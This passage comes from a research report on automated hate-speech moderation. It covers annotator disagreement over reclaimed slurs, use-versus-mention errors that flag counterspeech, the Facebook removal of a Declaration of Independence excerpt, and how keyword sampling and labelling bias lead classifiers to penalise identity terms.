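The experiments averaged over gay listeners, but Chance and colleagues looked at how members of a group differ. They collected about 12,000 posts from X containing the f-word (the slur for gay men), the n-word or the b-word, added examples from existing hate-speech datasets, and chose 100 texts for each slur. Twenty-one annotators finished the task, all from a community that had reclaimed the slur they worked on: LGBTQIA+ people for the f-word, Black people for the n-word and women for the b-word.

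The annotators answered seven questions about each post, including what kind of reclamation it showed, whether the use was derogatory, and whom it targeted. The last two questions are the best test of the in-group exemption. Annotators had to suppose that the author belonged to the group and say whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, and then answer again supposing that the author did not belong. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low throughout:

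| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Overall figure for the slur | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The overall figures appear to be averages across all seven questions, including an optional one about secondary context on which agreement was close to zero, so they don't measure agreement about acceptability. The row for in-group authors does, and its values never exceed 0.20, while researchers usually regard 0.80 as high. Annotators were still far from agreeing about acceptability when they were told that the speaker belonged to their own group.

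Alpha can be near zero even when almost everyone gives the same answer. If 95% of answers were "report" and the exceptions fell at random, two annotators would agree on about 90% of posts, but alpha would be roughly zero because chance alone would produce that much agreement. This may partly explain the alpha of −0.06 for outsiders who use the n-word. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only members should use it, which doesn't suggest that the community is divided over outsiders.

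Some of the disagreement also came from missing context. Annotators saw only the text of a post, without the poster's profile, the replies or the surrounding conversation. One annotator took a joke about women who "want a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some f-word posts were about cigarettes, and one b-word post was about a dog. A friend of the poster would have understood many of these, so the study probably overstates how much members would disagree about posts from people they know. However, moderation systems often lack the same context the annotators did.

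The interviews suggest that more context would not remove some disagreements. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators, three about the f-word and two each about the n-word and the b-word. One participant said that "different people are just going to have a different emotional response." A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and considered it gay men's language, and therefore out-group language. A system that recorded this person as "LGBTQIA+" would grant an exemption for a word they don't regard as theirs. Another interviewee said "any word really" could cause harm, depending on the intention behind it. A third said Black speakers more often reclaim the n-word ending in "-a", while the "-er" form more strongly signals malice. Interviewees who discussed the b-word said older speakers mostly used it as an insult, while younger ones were more likely to reclaim it.

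A sample of 21 people is too small to show how common these views are. Six annotated the n-word posts, and the paper gives both six and nine as the number for each of the other slurs. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people who work in artificial intelligence, so most were highly educated and already knew the debates about moderation. Some had grown up outside the United States, including one in Nigeria, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between countries. Of the 54 people who answered the first survey, 33 dropped out or were not included by the end. The researchers also selected the posts non-randomly, using a toxicity classifier to pick texts that it scored as either highly toxic or not toxic.

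Many projects recruit in-group annotators and treat their majority verdict as correct, which assumes that any few members can speak for the rest. Even a small sample is enough to refute that assumption. With six annotators and an alpha of 0.17, a different six could easily reach a different verdict on many posts. Chance and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is information about the community and that researchers should not treat it as annotator error.

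Agreement can be higher. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project in which 165 native speakers judged whether LGBTQ+ terms in social media posts were reclaimed. Alpha was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+, so these figures measure agreement across a mixed public, not among LGBTQ+ people alone. Much of the Italian data was also easy to label. In the test posts, a respelled version of the Italian f-slur appeared only in reclaimed uses, while annotators labelled five of the 456 posts containing "trans" as reclaimed. "Trans" is normally a plain self-designation, so a "not reclaimed" label on it doesn't mean that the post attacked anyone.

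If members disagree about a post, an exemption needs another way to choose between their judgments. Platforms could let users set their own filters, which avoids a single verdict but can fail in the same way as a word list. In an earlier study of such filters, which Chance and colleagues cite, a participant pointed out that a switch for hiding the n-word would be a particular problem for African American users who reclaim it.

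### Finding out who is speaking

Despite their disagreements, the annotators considered who was speaking, which the Perspective API toxicity classifier could not do. Chance and colleagues compared its "identity attack" score for each post with the share of annotators who would report that post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author, but only 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. Perspective gave no post containing the n-word a score below 0.40, in effect treating every author as an outsider.

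The assumed speaker made much less difference for the other slurs. The gaps for the f-word were 0.31 with an in-group author and 0.30 with an out-group one, and for the b-word they were 0.18 and 0.22. Perspective's score for a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it. That is a vocabulary error, which information about the author would not fix. Knowing the speaker would therefore help most with the n-word. The audit *Policy Over Purpose* later tested language models on the same posts.

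MultiPRIDE tested whether systems are better at telling reclaimed from non-reclaimed uses of LGBTQ+ terms when they have information about the author. It was a shared task, in which organisers give many teams the same data and rank the results, at EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Nineteen teams classified posts from 2020 to 2022, first with only the post and then, in a separate version of the task, with the option of using the author's profile biography, which was available for Italian and Spanish.

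| Language | Posts | Labelled reclaimed | Best score, post only | Best score, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.778 | 0.738 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.642 | – |

The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all others. When reclaimed posts are rare, this average makes systems look better at recognizing them than they are. A system that labelled every English post "not reclaimed" would find no reclaimed uses and still score about 0.48. One of the better English entries, described in *NamDang at MultiPride@EVALITA 2026* (Dang, Vo and Dang, 2026), had a macro F1 of 0.63, but its F1 was 0.94 for non-reclaimed posts and only 0.32 for reclaimed ones.

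Adding biographies mostly didn't help. The results from Ferrando and colleagues allow 24 comparisons between a run with biographies and its counterpart without them, including the organisers' own baselines. Adding biographies lowered the score in 15 comparisons, by up to 0.15, and raised it in nine, by up to 0.03. The organisers had expected an improvement because reclamation depends heavily on who is writing.

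Missing biographies can't explain the result. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92% of the Italian training posts and 94% of the Spanish ones came with a biography. But many biographies contained nothing useful, and teams complained that entries such as "Music lover" and "Madrid" added noise. In one reclaimed Spanish post, the writer used a local slur to announce having woken up gayer than ever, but the biography identified the writer only as an architect in Popayán, Colombia.

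MultiPRIDE is therefore stronger evidence against the usefulness of profile biographies than against that of identity itself. It also did not test biographies in English, where identity might have helped most, because the English data had none. Dang and colleagues found English the hardest language, partly because telling in-group from out-group use often depended almost entirely on who the speaker was.

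To get more information from the profiles, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to predict whether each author belonged to the LGBT community. They gave it the author's post and biography and told it to consider writing style and anything else that seemed relevant. The model labeled the author as LGBT for about 40% of the training posts in both languages. The researchers then trained a smaller model to reproduce those predictions and combined it with a second model trained to detect reclaimed use.

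The combined system did no better than a standard classifier that read the same post and biography. In development tests, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the standard classifier, and neither difference was statistically significant. It also misclassified some openly hostile posts as reclaimed, including one that used anti-gay slurs for a group of people and hoped the coronavirus would clear them out. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that a guess about the author may have outweighed plain evidence of hostility in the text, but they could not establish the cause. An in-group exemption that relies on such guesses could also let hostile posts through.

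### What it costs to ask

The smaller model matched the language model's guesses 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish. Nobody checked those guesses against what the users said about themselves, so these figures don't measure how accurately the model classified people. Even 79% accuracy would be poor when the group is small. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are gay and a system classifies 79% of both gay and straight users correctly. It would correctly identify about 40 gay users but label about 200 straight users as gay, so about five out of six people given the exemption would be straight. That share would be lower among people who post reclaimed slurs, but the system would still have to guess about everyone whose post contained the word.

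Correct guesses may do more harm than wrong ones. A platform that infers sexual orientation to moderate posts has created a record of who is gay, including people who have told nobody. Hackers could steal that record, courts could demand it, and in countries where gay sex is a crime, its exposure could lead to arrest. Even without a leak, a change in which of a user's posts stay up could reveal what the platform has concluded about them. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve hate-speech detection because it supports surveillance.

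Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent and the danger of stereotyping. They used the labels only to train the model and published no results about individual users, and on their project page they rule out using it to infer or expose anyone's identity. They describe the label as a sign of affiliation or solidarity, not a judgment about identity. But their prompt was a yes-or-no question about whether the user was part of the LGBT community, and a company that copied the method would have a record of the answers.

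A platform could instead let people declare that they belong to a group. That suits users who are already open about it but leaves out those who are not, who may have the most reason to value a place where they can talk freely. A user whose self-directed joke is removed from Facebook may also have to come out to the company to get the post back. Disclosure carries other risks. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed described losing access to Facebook Marketplace because the word "trans" appeared in their profile.

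Declared membership would also be easy to fake. Users in the MultiPRIDE data had no reason to lie in their biographies, since nothing depended on them. If a rainbow flag in a profile protected a post from removal, people who wanted to abuse gay users would have a reason to add one. A platform could ask for proof, but it is hard to imagine what would prove that someone is gay, and users would probably not want a social media company to collect it.

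The post itself already contains some of the evidence that the speaker's identity would provide. Chance and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts annotators would report, and it relied most often on whether the author was assumed to be in-group. The study design partly explains this, because each post appeared twice with only that detail changed. The model also often relied on whether the use was derogatory and whether the slur was aimed at the author. Annotators who considered a post derogatory tended to treat it the same way regardless of who wrote it, although the sample was too small for that pattern to be statistically significant. A rule based on whom the slur targets can protect a man who uses the f-slur about himself without requiring him to prove that he is gay. An impostor could also use this rule, but only for slurs aimed at himself.

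## Quotation, proper names and discussion of a word

Asking whom a slur targets doesn't help much when the writer isn't aiming the word at anyone. A historian quoting a segregation sign and a tenant reporting a landlord's insult both have to write words they would never apply to anyone themselves, but they are mentioning those words rather than using them.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of mention from linguistics. A writer mentions a word when the word refers to a property of itself, such as its spelling or the fact that somebody said it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" and "Dan said 'bananas'" mention it.

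A quick way to tell the two apart is to substitute another name for the same group. Replacing "colored" with "Black" in "We don't want colored people on this street" (sentence D) hardly changes the meaning. In "The sign over the fountain read 'Colored'" (B), the same change makes a true report false, because the sentence is about the wording of the sign.

Substitution can't show whether the writer agrees with the words. People may quote an insult to expose it or to insult someone with it, so a moderation system has to establish whose words they are and then whether the writer endorses them. *xList-Hate* (2026) breaks the judgment about hate speech into a checklist and includes a separate question about endorsement, to avoid false positives on posts that quote, report or analyse hateful language.

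### Names, signs and dictionaries

"She joined the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1951" (A) is the easiest case, although it fits the definition loosely. The writer uses the whole name to refer to an association and doesn't use "Colored" to describe anybody. Linguists often count proper names as mentioned language, and Gligorić and colleagues left them out of their experiments. The capital letters and fixed wording identify the name, so an operator could add it to a list of exempt names.

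The exemption should cover only the name, because a post calling for someone to burn down the association's offices is a threat even if it uses the name correctly. Personal names can also contain group terms. One removed video was about Udaiya Chamar, whose second name is also the name of a caste.

In B, the verb "read" and the quotation marks show that the writer is quoting the word. A reader can tell from the sentence alone that the writer isn't attacking anyone. If no such sign existed, the sentence would be false, but it still wouldn't be an attack. A dictionary entry or an argument about whether "colored" is offensive is just as clear, and usually contains a phrase such as "the word" or "the term".

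Indirect speech shows less clearly than direct quotation who chose a word. In "The landlord told her he didn't rent to colored people", "colored" could be the landlord's word or the writer's, though the date or the rest of the page might help settle which. With an outdated term this hardly matters, because the refusal to rent is clearly the landlord's. It would matter more if the sentence contained a slur, since the writer might have supplied it.

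### Quoting an insult to condemn it

Suppose somebody posts: "My neighbour told me, 'We don't want colored people on this street.' I'm disgusted." The post repeats the neighbour's hostile sentence, but the reporting verb and quotation marks attribute it to the neighbour, and the writer's last sentence rejects it. A reader can see all this from the post alone, but can't tell whether the story is true.

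A post like this is counterspeech, or speech that challenges hateful or false claims. Counterspeech often has to repeat what it challenges, and people writing quickly online often leave out the quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues tested how moderation systems handle it. They used pairs of posts from existing datasets, in which a reply contested a hateful or false statement. Experts had written the replies to hate speech. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of text shared by a statement and its reply averaged about three and a half words.

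The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned the problematic language. GPT-4, then one of the best models available, mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech for use. They then asked these models and several classifiers a moderator's question, whether the text was hate speech:

| System | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
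| Perspective API (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The margins of error are about five to ten percentage points, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. But even the best system would have removed roughly one in eleven replies written to oppose hatred.

Confusing use with mention seems to be part of the reason. For hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use, against 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. This is a correlation, and some replies may be harder both to identify as mentions and to judge as harmless. The share of replies flagged also varied with the group being defended, at 12.2% for Jewish people, 9.1% for people of color and 1.2% for women.

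GPT-4 flagged replies to hate speech more often when they contained quotation marks (28.6%) than when they did not (7.2%). The percentages suggest that only about seven replies had quotation marks, too few to trust the size of the gap, but a larger group of replies to misinformation showed the same pattern. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people who quote word for word tend to quote harsher language. Quotation marks, which show human readers that the words are someone else's, therefore often appear with words that trigger a classifier.

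Changing the prompt corrected some of the errors. The researchers gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, showed it worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech it flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. The examples alone brought it down to 5.0%, and the instruction alone to 5.4%.

The full prompt also reduced the share of hateful posts GPT-4 caught, from 80.0% to 77.6%. For every thousand posts of each kind, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 73 fewer replies and missed about 24 more hateful posts. On a platform where hateful posts outnumbered such replies by more than about three to one, the prompt would add more errors than it removed. It could still be worth using if wrongly silencing someone who objects to abuse is worse than missing one more abusive post.

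### Tests since 2024

Later tests have mostly found the same weakness. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) contains test posts in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, modelled on the English test set HateCheck. Models struggled with the counterspeech posts, which quote or answer hate speech to oppose it.

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and sorted a sample of their false positives by cause. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% of the sampled false positives, depending on the service. These percentages depend on how much counterspeech the datasets contained, and they don't measure how often a service flags counterspeech.

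Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) make the most controlled comparison of use with mention in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* They wrote test sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters. In 72 pairs, one sentence uses a slur against women as an insult, and the other condemns the use of the same slur, as in "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong". A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so a model that flags every slur scores zero on these pairs.

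The best of five simple classifiers got about 82% of these pairs right. It flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the insults. On a larger version of the test, with sexist remarks that contained no slur and harmless sentences about women, the strongest classifier wrongly flagged 32% of the condemnations. The slurs were hidden from the classifiers in both versions, so these errors came from the surrounding words.

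A large language model labelled every sentence correctly, but the same model had helped write the test, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its score as an upper bound. They also found an example of how such tests can mislead. In an existing set of 500 Hinglish comments, the placeholders that hid offensive words appeared only in the misogynistic comments, so a rule that checked only for a placeholder scored 100%.

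The audit *Policy Over Purpose* asked five language models to sort posts containing slurs into eight contexts, including quotation, counterspeech, discussion of the slur and recollection of hearing it. The models chose correctly 23% to 35% of the time. When the prompt defined the contexts, four of the models reached 30% to 41%, while the fifth, WildChat, fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Some of these mistakes would be harmless, since a moderator would probably leave up both quotations and recollections. The human annotators also often disagreed about the contexts.

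Most models in these tests were well behind the best available by late 2026, so the error rates are a poor guide to the newest systems. The rates are still relevant to platforms that run older or cheaper models.

### Quotation without comment

A post may quote a remark without commenting on it, as in "Heard at the residents' meeting: 'We don't want colored people on this street.'" The text shows that somebody else said the words, but not why the writer is repeating them. The writer may be exposing the speaker or enjoying the remark. Most of the evidence that would settle this is in the account's other posts, the replies and the audience.

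Even people who design tests disagree about such sentences. Yadav and Bhardwaj give "She was called [slur]" as an example of misogynistic use, but the speaker could equally be a friend of the woman reporting the insult. The language model that labelled their test marked two sentence patterns as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it.

In 2018, The Vindicator, a small newspaper in Liberty County, Texas, was publishing the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in twelve parts before the Fourth of July. According to Snopes, the first nine appeared on schedule, but the tenth, due on 2 July, did not. It contained the colonists' complaint that King George III had turned "the merciless Indian Savages" against them. Facebook sent a notice that the post "goes against our standards on hate speech". The notice also warned that the paper could lose its account after further violations,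 The Washington Times (2018) reported. The managing editor, Casey Stinnett, wondered in print whether to risk posting the last two parts.

Facebook restored the post on 3 July and apologised. It had not objected to the other eleven parts, so headlines about Facebook censoring the Declaration of Independence exaggerated how much of the text was removed.

The notice, the restoration and the apology are well documented, but the cause is less certain. Stinnett wrote that the paper "cannot be certain exactly what triggered Facebook's filtering program" and that he suspected the phrase "Indian Savages". *Facebook Celebrates July 4th by Censoring the Declaration of Independence*, from the Western Journal, a partisan conservative outlet, quotes that passage and a Facebook spokesperson, who put the mistake down to "misunderstanding that it was a quote" and added that the phrase could break the rules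 in another context. Gizmodo reported the same position. Snopes reported that a spokesperson had confirmed Stinnett's theory by email, but it did not quote the email.

Stinnett also inferred that software had made the decision. "The removal of the post was an automated action," he wrote, as quoted by McCarthy (2018) in *Did Facebook remove, censor the Declaration of Independence?* Snopes blamed an algorithm too. They are probably right, but in the statements these outlets quoted directly, Facebook mentioned only a mistake among millions of weekly reports. The company used both artificial intelligence and human reviewers at the time, according to Euronews (2018).

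It is also unclear what prompted the correction. Kelleher (2018), in *Facebook Reportedly Apologizes After Flagging the Declaration of Independence as Hate Speech*, reported that the newspaper had appealed. But Stinnett had complained that Facebook didn't make it easy to appeal or even ask for an explanation, so the company may have been responding to the publicity.

As Snopes reprints it, the post opened by inviting readers to read through the Declaration, labelled the passage as part 10 and put it in quotation marks. A system that gave any weight to this context would have identified the words as dating from 1776.

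"Merciless Indian Savages" was already an insult when Thomas Jefferson wrote it, so the case is about quoting demeaning language and offers little evidence about outdated terms. Christian Britschgi, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the phrase "clearly racist" but still objected to its removal. He argued that Facebook was whitewashing the country's founding by deleting that excerpt while allowing the others. This is a strong argument for leaving up historical quotations even when the person quoting them adds no criticism, because the offensive line may be the one readers most need to see. Anyone who publishes an archive of old texts will face the same problem repeatedly.

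### Dialogue and lyrics

A novel might contain the sentence "'We don't want colored people on this street,' said Mrs Pruitt, and shut the door." The speech tag and past tense suggest fiction, and the words are Mrs Pruitt's. But a reader can't tell from this sentence whether the novel presents her bigotry critically or with approval, and may need several chapters to find out. A first-person narrator is even harder to judge, because the words may not be in quotation marks. Knowing the title and author would help more than reading the sentence more closely.

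There is little evidence about how systems handle fiction. Mahomed and colleagues, whose work Hartmann and colleagues summarise, used GPT to generate 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial portion of them, and some genres more than others. But the study tested synopses rather than dialogue, and the service could flag a crime show's synopsis even if it contained no group term.

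Song lyrics are harder because fans rarely mark them as quotations. A fan who posts a line containing the n-word may expect friends to recognise the song, but to a moderation system the line looks like the fan's own words. Line breaks and musical-note emoji are weak clues. The post usually doesn't name the song or artist, so the system can't identify the source unless it recognises the lyric.

Recognising that a post quotes a song may not settle whether the post is acceptable. If a Black rapper's line is a reclaimed use, a white fan who repeats it is quoting a use that the fan isn't entitled to make. On the view that slurs offend because outsiders are banned from using them, quoting the line may not excuse the fan. Someone who thinks the fan is only repeating the rapper's words will be more forgiving. A platform has to decide whether to allow such quotations, however well it detects them.

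### Quotation as cover

Someone who wants to insult a Black user can write, "As my grandfather used to tell people like you, 'We don't want colored people on this street.'" The phrase "people like you" aims the quotation at the reader, so the text is enough to identify the attack, even if the grandfather really said it.

If the writer leaves out the grandfather and posts only the quoted sentence under a Black family's photograph, the text alone is not enough to judge the post, and the system would need to know what it replies to. A question such as "Is [slur] still offensive?" can also be harassment when one account asks it under the posts of ten strangers from the group it targets. A system that judges each post separately will miss that pattern.

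Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning a word can hide the speaker's real intention, and that people can use counterspeech to harass opponents. Their experiment tested only mentions in replies written to oppose hate or misinformation, so the fall to 1.6% doesn't measure how many disguised insults the same prompt would let through. A test of the prompt should include such insults.

### Warning, reduced reach or removal

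There are serious reasons not to treat mention as automatically safe. Someone who quotes abuse to condemn it may spread it to thousands of people who would not otherwise have seen it. Readers who have been attacked with a slur may be hurt by seeing it again, even in quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues note that people dispute whether writers should mention some slurs at all, especially when an inoffensive alternative is available. Writers often have one, as in "He called me the n-word," which reports the abuse without repeating the slur. But an alternative can weaken evidence, and a historian transcribing a document can't always use one.

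Hartmann and colleagues list options a platform has besides removing a post or doing nothing, including age limits, trigger warnings and leaving the post out of recommendations. They didn't test the effects of these options, so the case for each has to rest on the kind of harm involved.

A warning makes sense when the harm comes from meeting a slur unexpectedly. It lets readers decide whether to open a graphic account of racist abuse, and it leaves the account intact. A warning on sentence A would be absurd, because it would hide a civil-rights organisation's name as if the name were abuse. An outdated term in a name or a historical quotation doesn't normally need a warning.

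Reduced reach is better suited to a quotation posted without comment whose purpose is unclear. Followers can still see it and supply the missing context, while the platform avoids showing it to strangers. The drawback is for people reporting abuse, who may want as many readers as possible and may never find out that the platform has limited their audience. A platform that limits a post's reach should therefore tell the author and allow an appeal.

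Neither measure is enough when somebody uses a quotation to attack a person directly. The target still receives the insult, and a warning screen only adds a click before they read it. Removal is better in these cases, whether or not the words are in quotation marks.

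## How classifiers learn to treat a word as the offence

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled posts and has no rules about quotation marks, proper names or who may use a term. If a group term appears mostly in posts labelled abusive, it can raise the score of any post that contains it, including posts that condemn abuse. The problem begins with how researchers search for abusive posts to use as training data.

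### Searching for abuse by keyword

Abuse is rare in ordinary traffic. At the 2.7% rate that Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky, a researcher would have to read about 37,000 posts to find 1,000 unsafe ones. Searching for words that abusive people use takes much less work.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that many researchers had used to train hate-speech classifiers. The first collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate-speech vocabulary. Annotators labelled 1,430 of its 24,783 tweets as hate speech and 19,190 as offensive but not hateful, so only about one tweet in six was neither. A classifier trained on this collection gets many posts that contain the search terms but little ordinary conversation by the same people about the same subjects.

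### Labelling without context

Paid online workers labelled the tweets in both collections. Sap and colleagues used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the first collection and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

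The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, but only 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly marked tweets as abusive at rates of 26% and 4.5%, respectively. A developer who compared accuracy alone would have missed the problem, because the first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94% against 88%). This was possible only because annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive.

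The dialect estimates could be wrong, so Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. The classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American users "offensive". This counts as bias only if Black and white users are about equally offensive on average, which the researchers assumed but did not test.

To find out whether missing context had affected the labels, they ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of workers. One group received only the tweet. Another also received the tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The researchers asked the remaining group to consider the author's likely race directly. Five workers in each group judged each tweet. These were the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

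| Information given to workers | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Every difference from the first row is statistically significant except the one for dialect in the "offensive to you" column. The tweets were the same in every row, so some of the labels in the first row must reflect what workers assumed about the writer.

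The experiment can't show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid looking prejudiced. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the new labels to see whether it made fewer mistakes. The tweets they used included reclaimed uses of the n-word as well as ordinary dialect, but the experiment provides no evidence about outdated terms.

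Some researchers tell annotators to ignore context, even when they could guess it. For *Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection* (2023), Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues asked employees of the game company Ubisoft to judge lines of game chat. They told the employees not to infer the author's intent but to "simply consider the line in itself".

### When a word becomes evidence of abuse

In an invented example, developers have 10,000 labelled comments, of which 1,000 are abusive. "Colored" appears in 100 comments, of which 60 are abusive and 40 are acceptable. A classifier using only that word would therefore give it a score of 60%, compared with an abuse rate of 10% across all comments.

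The word's likelihood ratio measures how much more common it is in abusive comments than in acceptable ones:

(60 / 1,000) / (40 / 9,000) = 13.5

Before we consider its words, the odds that a comment is abusive are 1 to 9. Multiplying 1/9 by 13.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which is the same 60% probability.

Suppose that "people" has a likelihood ratio of 2, perhaps because abusive comments often generalise about groups. A comment with both words has odds of 1.5 × 2, or 3 to 1, and a score of 0.75, which is above a threshold of 0.7 although neither word is an insult. The calculation treats the two words as independent evidence, as some simple classifiers do.

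If every other word is neutral, the five sentences from the start of the report get these scores:

| Sentence | Words that count | Score | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) "She joined the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1951." | colored, people | 75% | Wrongly flagged |
| (B) "The sign over the fountain read 'Colored'." | colored | 60% | Left up |
| (C) "I'm Coloured, from Cape Town." | none | 10% | Left up |
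| (D) "We don't want colored people on this street." | colored, people | 75% | Flagged |
| (E) "She packed the colored pencils." | colored | 60% | Left up |

C gets a low score only because the training comments didn't include the British spelling. Adding the ordinary words "and people obeyed it" to B would raise its score to 75% and get it removed. The classifier catches D, but D's hostility doesn't affect its score. If "Black" replaced "colored" in D, and "Black" were equally common in both kinds of comment, the score would drop to 18% and the classifier would miss the attack.

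Most current classifiers can take account of combinations of words. One trained on many comments about colored pencils could learn that "pencils" makes abuse unlikely. But it needs examples, and if none of the 40 acceptable comments mentions the NAACP, nothing in training corrects the score for A.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, described this problem in early versions of Jigsaw's own toxicity classifier. Classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 868 comments in the data Dixon and colleagues released contained "gay" and that 57.4% of them were toxic, close to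 the invented 60% for "colored".

The classifiers had learned a real pattern in how people used "gay" on those pages. That pattern does harm when someone applies it to a site where gay people talk about their lives. Its strength varied by term. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "homosexual" four times, but "black" was only about 1.2 times as common.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, later found similar differences in Perspective. For *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, it tested 198 phrases in English, French and German, changing the words that described the writer. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32% for toxicity, while the same sentence with "French man" in place of "Black woman" scored 3%. A comment introduced as the story of a gay man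 scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

Of these examples, only the German one would have been removed at a threshold of 0.7. But a raised score still matters, because it takes less from the rest of the comment to reach the threshold. Someone who writes "as a Black woman" and then swears mildly is closer to the threshold than a French man who swears in the same way.

### One threshold for everyone

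If a classifier scores comments about one group higher than similar comments about another, an operator who applies the same threshold to every post will treat the groups differently. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier and comments about tall, average and short people. Within each group, a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one 93% of the time. When the groups are combined, the figure falls to 79% because the word "short" raises the score of every comment containing it. A threshold that works well for comments about tall people then flags many harmless ones about short people.

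The operator could set a higher threshold for comments that contain "short", but no special threshold for "colored" would separate A from D.

The choice of threshold also affects how biased a classifier appears. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) warns that this effect can be drastic and proposes measures that don't depend on a threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag three of the five sentences, 0.7 would wrongly flag one, and 0.8 would flag none and so miss the attack.

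It was hard to know what a given Perspective threshold meant. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject Jigsaw's claim that a score is the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. They point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which is far from true of any real website. In the worked example, that adjustment would change the starting odds from 1:9 to 1:1. "Colored" alone would then score 13.5 / 14.5, or 93%, and a threshold of 0.7 would catch every sentence except C. Hartmann and colleagues also found that researchers often chose thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and didn't report them.

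Van Dorpe and colleagues compared two classifiers that erred in opposite directions. They made 16,008 lines of game chat by combining 46 terms with 22 sentence patterns, such as "you play like a" followed by a description of a person. For lines containing "black", Ubisoft's own classifier, ToxBuster, caught nearly all the toxic ones, but only 58% of its flags were correct. At a threshold of 0.5, 89% of Perspective's flags were correct, but it caught only 54% of the toxic lines. These figures are approximate, because four employees labelled only 1,363 lines and a statistical model estimated the labels for the rest.

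### Reclaimed slurs in the tests

A slur usually gives a classifier stronger evidence of abuse than "gay" or "black" does, so reclaimed uses are harder to separate from attacks. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses 3,728 short English posts to test 29 abilities, including recognising a reclaimed slur. Five trained annotators checked each post, and the researchers dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. The 81 posts for reclaimed slurs covered five words.

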